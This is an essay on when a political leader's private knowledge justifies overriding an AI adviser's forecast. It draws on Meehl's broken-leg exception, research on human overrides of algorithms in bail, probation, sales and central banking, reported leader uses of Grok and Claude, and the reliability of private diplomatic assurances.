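# When a political leader's private knowledge justifies overriding an AI adviser

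## What the broken-leg exception is and how it applies to political leaders

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a political leader forecasts and a recommended course of action, and leaves the decision to the leader. Its inputs may include much of what has been published but not the phone call the leader had last night. The leader may also have an unpublished promise from another government (a private assurance), a count of the votes a policy will lose at home, or an impression of a rival from an afternoon in the same room. Private knowledge is information like this, which is relevant to the decision but missing from the adviser's inputs. A leader who acts against the adviser's recommendation overrides it. Even an entirely honest adviser can be wrong because it lacks a fact, so some overrides must be right, but it is difficult to tell which ones.

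In the 1950s, psychologists argued over the closely related question of whether a clinician should ever set aside a statistical formula. They still use the example of a man with a broken leg.

### Meehl's example

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave this example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the prediction. Even a well-built formula can have no term for broken legs, because they are so rare that the data behind it may contain none. The observer can predict better than the formula in this case without being good at predicting cinema visits in general.

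Meehl meant the exception to be narrow. In a 1957 paper, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?", he granted that people mostly have to use their heads, because for most questions no formula exists. Where a formula does exist and its prediction differs from his own, he would use his head if the situation was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. He also explained why a broken leg is so clear. A fracture is an objective fact that anyone can establish with a little effort. Its effect on walking is close to certain, and everybody agrees about it. It stops people whatever their age or temperament, so the observer need not work out how it interacts with the rest of the man's character. The prediction also doesn't depend on a doubtful theory.

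The strictness makes sense because human judges rarely predict better than mechanical procedures. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies that compared human judgement with a mechanical procedure (an equation, a table or a computer program) in predicting things such as parole violation, psychiatric diagnosis and business bankruptcy. The mechanical procedure was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the human judges were more accurate in 8. A clear difference meant roughly 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the humans had all the information the formula used, plus more. Grove and Meehl hoped the eight studies favouring humans would point to a field where clinicians excel, but they found nothing the eight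 had in common and attributed the results to chance and the clinicians' extra information.

Grove and Meehl's 136 studies, however, exclude any in which each side had information the other lacked. A president who has learned something in a private phone call and an adviser that has read far more widely are in exactly that position. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, mention one study of chest pain that apparently made this kind of comparison, and warn that such comparisons are particularly hard to interpret. They also report exceptions from medicine, including one in which an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a standard scoring system, though a later version of the system beat that kind of judgement. The 136 studies therefore show that extra information usually fails to make informal judgement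 better than a formula, but not that someone with a decisive fact should defer to a formula that lacks it.

### Why people find too many broken legs

In a 1989 article in *Science*, the same three psychologists concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections are wrong than right. In a 1993 chapter, they added that in the few settings tested, people who tried to improve on a formula's output did worse than the formula alone.

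Part of their explanation is that knowing why something happened feels like being able to predict it. Once the outcome is known, an observer can nearly always find an earlier circumstance that seems to account for it. The same circumstance often leads to a different outcome, but someone who works backwards from the outcome does not see those cases. A prime minister who remembers an ally who kept a private promise can explain very well why the ally kept it, but she is less likely to have a list of the equally warm assurances that were not kept.

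Dawes and colleagues also describe how the University of Oregon's psychology department wanted to screen graduate applicants by grades and test scores. Before trusting the cut-off, Dawes secretly passed to his fellow committee members any applicant below it who seemed to have a particular strength that the scores missed. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was another applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The strengths were real but common, and they looked like exceptions only to someone reading one file at a time.

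### How a leader's knowledge measures up

The broken leg is a good exception mainly because it is certain, rare, decisive and easy for others to check. The three kinds of knowledge that leaders most often claim have these properties to very different degrees.

| | Certain | Rare | Decisive | Easy for others to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private assurance** | The words, yes; the deed, no | This promise is unique, but allies make such promises routinely | Only if the person promising controls the outcome | By anyone else on the call, or from a note of it |
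| **Domestic limit** | A fresh vote count, nearly; a hunch, no | No | Where the law requires the vote; elsewhere it is a cost | Usually, by party managers and pollsters |
| **Reading of a rival** | No | No; most leaders who meet a rival form one | Seldom | Hardly at all |

The closest political equivalent to a broken leg is probably a known vote count when the law requires a vote. Suppose a coalition partner told the prime minister this morning that it will vote against sending troops, and the troops cannot go without its votes. A plan that assumes they will go is then likely to fail, and her chief whip can confirm the partner's position within hours. But such objections are less rare than a broken leg. Coalition partners object to wars often enough that the adviser may have already allowed for it. If it has, a leader who adjusts for the objection again is double counting, treating evidence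 as new when the estimate already reflects it.

Assurances look stronger than they are, because the leader knows exactly what the other prime minister said and can mistake that for knowing what will happen. A promise depends on the person who made it still being willing and able to keep it when the time comes, whereas a broken leg keeps someone at home whatever anyone wants. A leader's impression of a rival is weaker evidence still. Doctors rarely disagree about an X-ray of a broken leg, but two leaders can meet the same man in the same week and form opposite impressions of him.

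Rare events also matter differently for a language model than for Meehl's formula, which had a short list of terms that did not include broken legs. A language model is trained on memoirs, diplomatic histories and news archives full of private promises, some kept and some not, so its estimate may already allow for the chance that a promise of this kind exists. Its information does not include this particular promise, however, so the leader's knowledge of it is still useful. Likelihood ratios can measure how useful, by comparing how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

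Leaders have less reason to override an AI adviser than Meehl's observer had to overrule the formula, because they can usually tell the adviser the missing fact in a sentence and ask again. The formula had no input for a broken leg, so the observer could only overrule it. Dawes and colleagues recommended something similar even for statistical models, urging people to "use their heads to improve their models" instead of combining the two case by case. Unless secrecy prevents it, a leader should give the adviser the fact before overriding its advice.

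### Leaders and chatbots in 2026

Heads of government already consult AI systems. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said before he took office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* (2026). As president, he caused an outcry when he responded to critics of an invitation to a cabinet meeting by posting that he had checked with Google's Gemini.

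The case nearest to strategy concerns Venezuela. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME magazine profile of Donald Trump, reports that in December 2025, with Elon Musk at the White House, Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Among other things, he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, then their president. Grok answered that Maduro was a repressive and unpopular dictator and that many people would probably celebrate. Many outlets repeated this account, which rests on an unnamed American official who was at the meeting, according to the Ukrainian outlet Babel. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* (Tomazin, 2026) quotes TIME's line that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

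Her headline claims much more than her text, which never shows Grok persuading anyone. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) points out that TIME does not report any recommendation to capture Maduro. Trump did not override Grok either, since its forecast gave him no reason to hold back. If the official is right, a president consulted a commercial chatbot about a foreign operation weeks before ordering it. These reports do not say how much of his own planning he disclosed. The conversations may still become public. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) reported on 30 October that House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia had asked the White House to preserve them, as they may qualify as official records.

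The forecast offers little reassurance, because plenty of people could have predicted that opponents of an unpopular ruler would cheer his fall. It also did not address most of the decision. Tomazin observes that nine months later Venezuelans had still had no chance to vote in free elections.

Alex de Waal, who studies conflict at Tufts University, ran an experiment that comes closer to strategic advice. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for a 2,000-word memo from the National Security Advisor to the president. The memo was to set out the possible outcomes of joining Israel in an attack on Iran that began with killing the Supreme Leader, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. Claude took about four minutes. It put the probability of a rapid political collapse in Iran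 at 10–15%, a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and a stalemate in which hardliners consolidate power at 35–45%. It put the probability of a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards near zero. Claude warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and urged the administration to weigh alternatives, including covert sabotage and sanctions.

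De Waal doesn't say when Claude wrote the memo, but the war had very probably already begun. His post opens by asking what Trump expected when he joined the attack, and a cut-off of 26 February reads like an instruction from someone looking back. De Waal checked that all the sources were dated on or before the cut-off, which is worth doing but tests only the citations. A model with later information, whether from training or a web search, could use it to choose old sources and set its probabilities. The prompt may also have reflected hindsight, since it specified both the partner and the opening move. Even without hindsight, the memo would be one forecast about one war, with two leading scenarios that could both come true. It is a fair demonstration of what an adviser can produce from public material alone, but very weak evidence of foresight.

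Forecasts recorded before the event and scored afterwards are much better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuously updated test of this kind called ForecastBench. In October 2025 it ranked the best language models above the general public and below superforecasters, people with a long record of unusual accuracy. It projected that the models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026, but that projection extended a trend and is no substitute for a result from late 2026. Many of the test's questions also come from prediction markets and regular data series, which only loosely resemble a secret decision in an ally's cabinet.

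Meehl's strictness about overriding formulas may not fully carry over to an AI adviser. The mechanical procedures in Grove and Meehl always gave the same output for the same input, and researchers had measured their accuracy on the task at hand. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, and a leader will seldom know how accurate it is on similar crises. Until someone measures that accuracy, the adviser is somewhere between a formula and a very well-read clinician, and the case for deferring to it is weaker than the 136 studies suggest.

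### Fact, weighing and goal

A leader who says "I know better" may mean any of three things, only one of which is a claim to private knowledge. De Waal's memo illustrates this, because a president could have rejected it on all three grounds.

The leader might have had a fact that the AI adviser lacked. The memo warned that American and Israeli target lists would differ, and that the two governments had to settle whose list to follow before the operation started. Suppose the Israeli prime minister had privately agreed to let Washington decide. The broken-leg test would apply to that agreement, because no public source would contain it and it bears directly on one of the main problems raised in the memo.

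Or he might have read the same public evidence and put the chance of rapid collapse at 50% instead of 10–15%. He would then be weighing shared facts differently, not adding a new one. This kind of claim has the least support in the research. Dawes and colleagues report that when the human and the model have identical data, the findings uniformly favour the model's way of combining it. Researchers have also split human judgements into the part that a simple weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce and the remainder, which is presumably intuition. The remainder had no relation to accuracy.

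Leaders often defend weighing the evidence differently by calling the crisis unique. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, using either a revolver with one live round or a revolver with five. The prisoner will never play again, but he still has every reason to care about the odds. Grove and Meehl do concede that choosing a comparison class is a real problem. A president could judge the attack by past air campaigns, past killings of heads of state, or past wars in the Gulf, and the figures will differ. He may have a good argument for one class over another, but that argument rests on facts the adviser also has, so he can put it to the adviser and hear the reply.

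The president might also have accepted every probability in the memo and still wanted to attack, because he cared more about crippling Iran's armed forces than about the price of oil or the length of the war. That is a difference in goals, and neither forecasts nor studies of prediction can settle it. He should tell the adviser his goal and ask which option looks best if that aim comes first. If he instead presents the goal as a fact, for instance by saying he knows the regime will fold, the adviser may raise the probability of collapse even though nothing in the world has changed, and then misjudge every option that depends on it.

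Impressions of a rival are the hardest to sort, since they mix the first two. Dawes and colleagues were similarly unsure whether to count a clinician's overall impression, which they call a gestalt judgement, as an input or as reasoning already done. A leader can at least separate what she observed from what she inferred. Suppose she saw the rival refuse three times to discuss a ceasefire and send his defence minister out of the room before talking about money. The adviser lacks those observations. Her belief that he is bluffing is an interpretation, and the adviser may reach a different one once she shares what she saw.

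## How often overrides based on private knowledge have been right

Nobody has published a count of how often leaders who overrode an AI adviser turned out to be right. Heads of government have used such advisers for only a short time, and they seldom disclose what the adviser recommended. In bail courts, probation offices, sales departments and the US central bank, researchers have compared people's overrides with what the formula or forecast would have achieved alone, and a leader's staff can start from those comparisons. US intelligence agencies offer a related test of whether secret information makes forecasts more accurate.

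### Bail judges

The most careful of these studies concerns bail, the decision whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a new offence, using facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the people it recommended for release and releasing 54% of those it recommended for detention.

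The judges' extra knowledge came from a written report containing facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and a detailed description of the charges. They usually made their decision from the report beforehand, then announced it over a video link in a hearing that rarely lasted five minutes. The study therefore tests what people do with additional facts on paper, and it has little bearing on impressions formed face to face.

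A judge may also override because she is more lenient than the algorithm's designers, without claiming to predict any better. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened had the algorithm released the 80% it scored as safest. The effect of judge *j*'s discretion is then

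Δ<sub>j</sub> = M<sub>j</sub> − M<sub>s(j)</sub>

where M<sub>j</sub> is the share of her released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest, and M<sub>s(j)</sub> is the same share under the algorithm at her release rate. A positive number means that her choices made things worse. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, scores zero. The measure thus separates a claim to know better from a difference in goals.

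A harder problem is that nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, and the algorithm would have released some of them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate their behavior because the court assigned judges to defendants almost at random within each shift. The judges therefore saw similar people, but they released very different proportions of them. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those she released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. They repeated this for a range of risk scores. Without the random assignment, the court's records are compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

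An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. If the court had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been about 14.7%. Among those the judges actually released, it was 15.9%, which suggests that the judges were jailing the safer people, though that gap is within the margin of error. The 90% estimate is also uncertain. Its rough 95% interval runs from about 78% to 100%, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above a fifth.

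The 90% figure supports the prediction that a judge picked at random from this group, and allowed to override whenever she likes, will probably do somewhat worse than the algorithm. It is not the chance that any particular override is wrong, because a judge with a poor average still gets some overrides right.

### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues found that performance in the earlier half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But few things in a judge's background predicted who would do well. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

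That better group includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably did do worse. As a group, they still cut misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the remaining judges raised it by 3.5 points.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike on everything it considered. To find out why their results differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference therefore seems to lie in how the judges used the information that the algorithm lacked.

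The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a court officer had recorded an aggravating factor, though both facts did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race. This evidence is weaker because the sample is small and people do not always know what sways them.

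Another test looked at how judges responded after police arrested someone for a homicide or another serious violent crime while that person was free awaiting trial. The arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the next four shifts the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The extra detentions fell mainly on low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not measurably fall. A prime minister whom one ally let down last month may similarly discount another ally's promise and feel she has learned from experience.

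Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of other professions with similar results. In one, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, the hiring managers who most often overrode a job test hired worse recruits. In the other, by Abaluck and colleagues, doctors who departed from guidelines on a heart condition usually had no measurable justification for doing so.

### Probation and parole officers

Probation officers, unlike most bail judges, supervise the people they assess. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers score each person on a 15-item tool and may then assign a different risk level from the one the tool gives. They did this for 10.6% of people, almost always raising the level.

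Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a ranking puts someone who is later rearrested above someone who is not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Among the people whose levels officers changed, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' revised levels 0.56. Much of the drop came from moving nearly everyone convicted of a sex offence to the top level, which is closer to a policy than to private knowledge. The discretionary overrides are a fairer comparison, and they lowered accuracy only from 0.67 to 0.63.

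But it still fell, even though officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. The most common reason, given in about a quarter of these cases, was substance abuse, which the tool already scored. This looks like double counting that both the officer and the supervisor missed. A leader's staff would probably miss it too if they asked only whether she had a reason. They also need to ask whether the adviser's estimate already includes that reason.

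When officers raised people from low risk, they mostly raised them one level. Of the people moved to that second level by a discretionary override, 7.6% were arrested again within two years, close to the 7.4% among people the tool had originally rated low and far below the 20.6% among those it had originally placed at the second level.

Closer supervision might have kept these people out of trouble, in which case the officers were right about the danger and also removed it. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate is 15.0% under either set of levels. But the overall rate has to be the same because both sets sort the same people, so their data can't show whether the explanation is right.

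*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found a pattern that fits the more generous explanation among 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose risk scores were next to a threshold between supervision levels. Where officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, new arrests within three years were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than where they followed it. Where they chose lighter supervision, arrests did not differ significantly. Assamidanov and Powell credit the officers' judgement. But if closer supervision reduces arrests for anyone who receives it, officers choosing people at random would have got the same result. The people the officers actually chose for closer supervision were also slightly older and had fewer past felony arrests than the rest, although more arrests for violence, so some may have avoided arrest anyway.

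The same ambiguity affects leaders' overrides. Like a judge's or officer's override, a leader's decision to send ships is an action as well as a forecast. If the ally then opens its ports, the leader may have read the ally correctly, or the ships may have persuaded the ally to open them.

Smaller studies of other risk tools also found that overrides did not improve predictions. According to Cohen and colleagues, assessors in Guay and Parent's 2018 study of 3,646 people in Canada changed the risk level in 237 cases, unusually lowering it more often than they raised it, but the revised levels still predicted less well. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023) found overrides for 32.5% of 597 young people in Quebec, with no gain in accuracy. In Ontario, where 94% of overrides raised the risk level, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level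 of Service Inventory* reports that the revised levels generally predicted worse. McCafferty's study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, which Cohen and colleagues also describe, found a decline in accuracy too small to be statistically significant.

### Sales forecasts

Company planners have a better record. For *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software forecast the demand for a product, and planners then adjusted the figure for circumstances the software did not account for. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

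Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, and small ones often did harm. A plausible explanation is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a promotion starting next month, and small changes when the number just feels slightly off. A leader who raises the adviser's probability of success from 30% to 34% after a warm phone call is probably acting on that kind of feeling. A real commitment made during the call would usually justify a larger change, and without one there may be no reason to change the estimate at all.

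Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism. Probation officers err towards pessimism instead, raising risk levels for people who then cause no more trouble than the tool predicted. Both patterns make sense if people lean towards what their job rewards. A sales department wants the product to sell, and an officer faces harder questions for underrating a dangerous person than for overrating a harmless one. A leader's staff could therefore ask which error would hurt her more politically, and be most sceptical of private knowledge that supports the politically safer choice.

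Planners also have an advantage that leaders lack. They forecast the same products over and over and soon learn whether they were right.

### Central bankers and their staff

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is the closest of these cases to a government taking advice. Its members have their staff's economic forecast when they prepare their own. They also have private information, including what regional bank presidents hear from local businesses.

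Christina and David Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether the members' forecasts added anything, using forecasts from 1979 to 2001. In essence they estimated the equation

outcome = a + b × (staff forecast) + c × (committee forecast) + error

If the committee's forecasts contain useful information that the staff's lack, *c* should be above zero. For inflation and unemployment, *c* was close to zero and *b* close to one, so someone with both forecasts would have done best to ignore the committee's. The results for economic growth were less clear, but they also gave little evidence that the committee's forecasts added information. The Romers also found that gaps between the two forecasts helped to predict unusual moves in interest rates. The committee apparently acted on its disagreements with the staff, even though those disagreements did not improve its forecasts.

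Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent argued in reply, in *A Defence of the FOMC* (2012), that the committee's published forecasts describe a bad case rather than its best guess. A policymaker who suspects her model of the economy is wrong may plan around a bad case, so that her policy works tolerably well even if that case arrives. A forecast of a bad case will naturally be less accurate than a forecast of the most likely one, and Ellison and Sargent show that this reading can account for all of the Romers' findings.

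If they are right, the committee was wiser than it looked. But their defence does not support the idea that it had superior private knowledge, because they attribute the gap between the forecasts to caution. A leader can be cautious in the same way without overriding the forecast, by accepting the adviser's probabilities and asking which option does the least damage if the bad case occurs.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the Romers' result. It rests on dozens of forecasts, whereas the bail study had tens of thousands of cases. Committee members each forecast on the assumption that the committee will adopt the policy they favour, while the staff assume a particular path for interest rates, so the two sets of forecasts don't rest on quite the same assumptions about policy. The staff forecast also combines models with a great deal of expert judgement, so the study compares decision-makers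 with a well-resourced team of human advisers rather than with a formula.

### Does secret information help?

Many political leaders would say their advantage is access to secrets. The nearest test of that comes from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a team of university researchers, recruited thousands of volunteers who worked from public sources. Intelligence analysts with security clearances answered some of the same questions on their own prediction market, where traders buy and sell bets on events and the prices serve as probabilities.

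In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in The Washington Post that the project's best volunteers had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. People have repeated the figure ever since, usually as proof that secrets are overrated. Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten compared the two groups more carefully in *Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market*. They found that the project's best method of pooling its volunteers' forecasts beat the analysts' prediction market. But this method was a statistical formula that gave more weight to people with good records, and it also beat ordinary prediction markets. The volunteers' own prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market.

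So the evidence that secret access made forecasts worse is weak. The better-supported finding is that it made no visible difference, though that has limits too. The analysts' market was thinly traded, and taking part was not their main job. The organisers also had to choose questions whose answers would become public, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date, and newspapers cover such questions heavily. Nobody checked whether the analysts held a relevant secret on each question. A prime minister who has a direct promise about the exact decision is in a stronger position than an analyst with general access to classified cables.

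Angelova and colleagues cite later work on the tournament by Satopää and colleagues, who found that the measures that raised forecasters' accuracy worked mainly by reducing noise in their judgement, and much less by giving them more information. The stronger bail judges look similar, in that their skill seems to have been in ignoring some of what was in front of them.

### When a person's extra context can win

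Human context can still be valuable. In *The Value of Context* (2024), Andrei Iakovlev and Annie Liang ask when someone should prefer a human evaluator to an algorithm. Their algorithm uses the same long list of facts about each person. The human uses fewer facts but can choose them to suit the case, as a doctor does when a patient's answer prompts an unexpected question. Iakovlev and Liang call the benefit of this tailoring the value of context.

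The paper's title suggests a defence of human judgement, and its model does show how a person can do better than a machine. She must know precisely how the facts relate to one another, so that she can tell which few matter in this case. Otherwise, seeing more facts is generally a greater advantage than choosing them well. The broken leg example easily meets this condition. A leader who knows that her counterpart's defence minister has just resigned may meet it too, if she also knows that only he could authorise the use of the bases. If she knows only that he has resigned and that the capital is tense, she has context but no clear idea what follows from it.

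Iakovlev and Liang's model treats the person and the algorithm as rivals, but a leader can tell her AI adviser about the resignation. The adviser can then do some of the tailoring that the model credits to the human, though only the leader can take account of what she can't or won't disclose.

There is also evidence that people can do at least as well as a mediocre tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on judges and risk algorithms and call the comparisons mixed. In one study they describe, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a widely used risk tool misclassified more defendants than judges working alone. In the first randomised field trial, which they also describe and which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation.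 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that Angelova and colleagues had only 62 judges to study when working out what the good ones do.

The studies probably disagree largely because they compared judges with different algorithms. When Angelova and colleagues reran their comparison with a more sophisticated model in place of the city's simple points system, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Overrides are less likely to succeed as the adviser improves, at least where the leader and the adviser have the same facts. A leader therefore needs some idea of how good her own adviser is before she applies a figure from any of these studies.

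Evidence from radiology is more encouraging. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Angelova and colleagues cite, seeing an algorithm's predictions made professional radiologists more likely to reach the correct decision on average only when they also had contextual information about the case.

### What carries over to statecraft

The safest lesson to apply to political leaders is that having extra information is a poor guide to whether an override will succeed. Bail judges, probation officers and central bankers all had it, and on average it did not help them. A leader's staff should therefore start by doubting an override, then consider whether the leader's particular piece of knowledge gives them a reason to change their minds.

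These averages don't show how much to doubt a particular override, because they mix every kind, from hunches to hard facts. None of the studies separates out the cases in which the person knew something as decisive as a broken leg. The averages are therefore a good guide to what happens when a leader overrides freely and often, but a much poorer guide to one override based on a single fact her staff can confirm. In the sales forecasts, the large adjustments were the useful ones, which suggests that such overrides do better, but the size of an adjustment is only a rough measure of how good the reason for it was.

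There are also few cases to study in statecraft. The bail judges averaged about 600 each, and Angelova and colleagues still warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to rate individual judges. A prime minister may decide on the use of force three or four times in her career. Her staff can't know whether she belongs with the 10%, and her years in office are no evidence that she does. The bail study's method can't be used either, because it depended on many judges being assigned similar defendants almost at random, and no second leader faces the same crisis. If she cancels an operation because of private knowledge, nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded.

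The scarcity of cases also weakens the adviser's claim, because there are not thousands of naval crises to test it on, as there were thousands of local defendants for the bail algorithm.

Deception, however, makes a leader's private knowledge less reliable. An out-of-state address misled some of the judges, but nobody had put it in the report to mislead them. Foreign governments choose what to tell a leader in private, knowing that she will act on it. Random errors partly cancel out over many decisions, but a deliberate falsehood always pushes a decision in the direction the liar wants. The adviser's public sources contain planted stories too, but other journalists and governments have had a chance to contradict those, and they have had no chance to contradict a remark made to one person on a secure line.

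Finally, a leader takes part in the events she is forecasting. The bail judges typically asked the defendant no questions, but she can ask the other prime minister what would change his mind, offer him something in return for the bases, and find out today what an outside observer could only guess. She also knows her own intentions, much as a sales planner knows about a promotion her company is about to launch. Knowledge of what her own side will do is probably her most dependable private knowledge, and she can easily pass it on to the adviser.

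Taking part in the conversation also makes her account of it less reliable. An ally who is asked "I can count on you, can't I?" will find it awkward to say no, so the yes she reports to her cabinet will partly reflect how she asked.

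## Testing a private assurance from another government

A leader can be wrong to rely on another government's private promise in three ways. She may have misheard it, the other government may not have meant it, or it may have meant it but later found it couldn't keep it. Her staff can check for these by asking what exactly the speaker said and who wrote it down, whether he had a reason to say it even if it was false, and whether he could deliver. They should ask in that order, because until they have the wording they can't tell what he might be lying about or what he would have to deliver.

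### Getting the words right

The staff should start from a note that someone other than the leader took during the call, and from the interpreter's version if there was one. If the only record is the leader's memory, they should trust the wording less. They should then write down what the speaker could do next month that would break the promise. "You will have our full support" is compatible with almost anything, even offering sympathy while closing a harbour to the leader's ships. But if the speaker said "Your ships can refuel at our naval base from the 10th, whatever the United Nations decides", turning the ships away after that date would break the promise.

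Research on published treaties suggests how much the wording matters. The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, measured only how often states joined their allies' wars, which was about a quarter of the time, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for Norway's defence research establishment. But many pacts apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many don't oblige anyone to fight. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, judged allies by what each treaty required and found that 74.5% kept their promises. Much of the apparent bad faith in the earlier studies came from counting states as unreliable when they withheld help they had never promised.

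Storm gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, whose members the United States promised to defend only against communist aggression. When Pakistan, a member, went to war with India in 1971, the treaty did not require the United States to do anything, but a separate 1959 agreement did.

When the military junta that ruled Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982, it expected the United States to stay neutral, though nobody seems to have promised this. The junta had some grounds for its expectation. Argentine officers were helping to train anti-communist fighters in Central America, which pleased the Reagan administration, and General Leopoldo Galtieri had been warmly welcomed in Washington shortly before he became president. But this goodwill concerned Central America and was not evidence of what the United States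 would do if Argentina attacked one of its closest allies. Reagan addressed that question in a phone call the night before the landing, when the Argentine fleet was already at sea. He warned Galtieri that Britain would fight and that relations with Washington would suffer.

Britain had a real, carefully worded private assurance. That same night Reagan wrote to Margaret Thatcher that his government was neutral on who owned the islands but would not be neutral about Argentina's use of force. For the next four weeks an outsider could easily have noticed only the neutrality. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, flew between the capitals as a mediator, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations, who genuinely sympathised with Argentina, argued against alienating it. But the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was quietly speeding supplies under his control to the British,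 including aviation fuel at Ascension Island and Sidewinder missiles. The United States openly backed Britain on 30 April.

### Why private words can carry little information

In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments that would both lose by fighting don't tell each other how strong and determined they are, and settle. Part of his answer was that each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. A government that is bluffing will claim to be ready to fight over a province, just as one that is ready would, in the hope of the same concession, so the listener learns little from the claim.

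An ally's private assurance has the same weakness as a threat, except that the leader giving it is tempted to sound friendly instead of fierce. A prime minister who intends to open his bases will say yes on the phone, but so may one who has privately decided against it, because he wants to hear the rest of the plan or avoid a quarrel that evening. He can find a reason to refuse later, and breaking the promise will do him little political harm at home because his voters never heard it.

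Scholars of crisis bargaining usually hold that a signal is believable when it exposes the sender to some loss. A leader who makes a public commitment will suffer for backing down, and one who moves troops has already spent money. A private remark involves neither loss, so under the standard theory it is the least believable of the three, as Katagiri and Min explain in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018).

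Other theorists have explained why governments still put so much effort into private talks. Shuhei Kurizaki argued in "Efficient Secrecy" (2007) that a private threat can work because it lets the other side give way without public humiliation, so choosing a private channel is not a sign of a bluff. Robert Trager's work on diplomacy points out that a government that hears a private threat may start to arm or look for new allies, which gives a government that doesn't mean the threat some reason not to make it. Others stress reputation, since a leader whose private statements prove false will have trouble being believed again.

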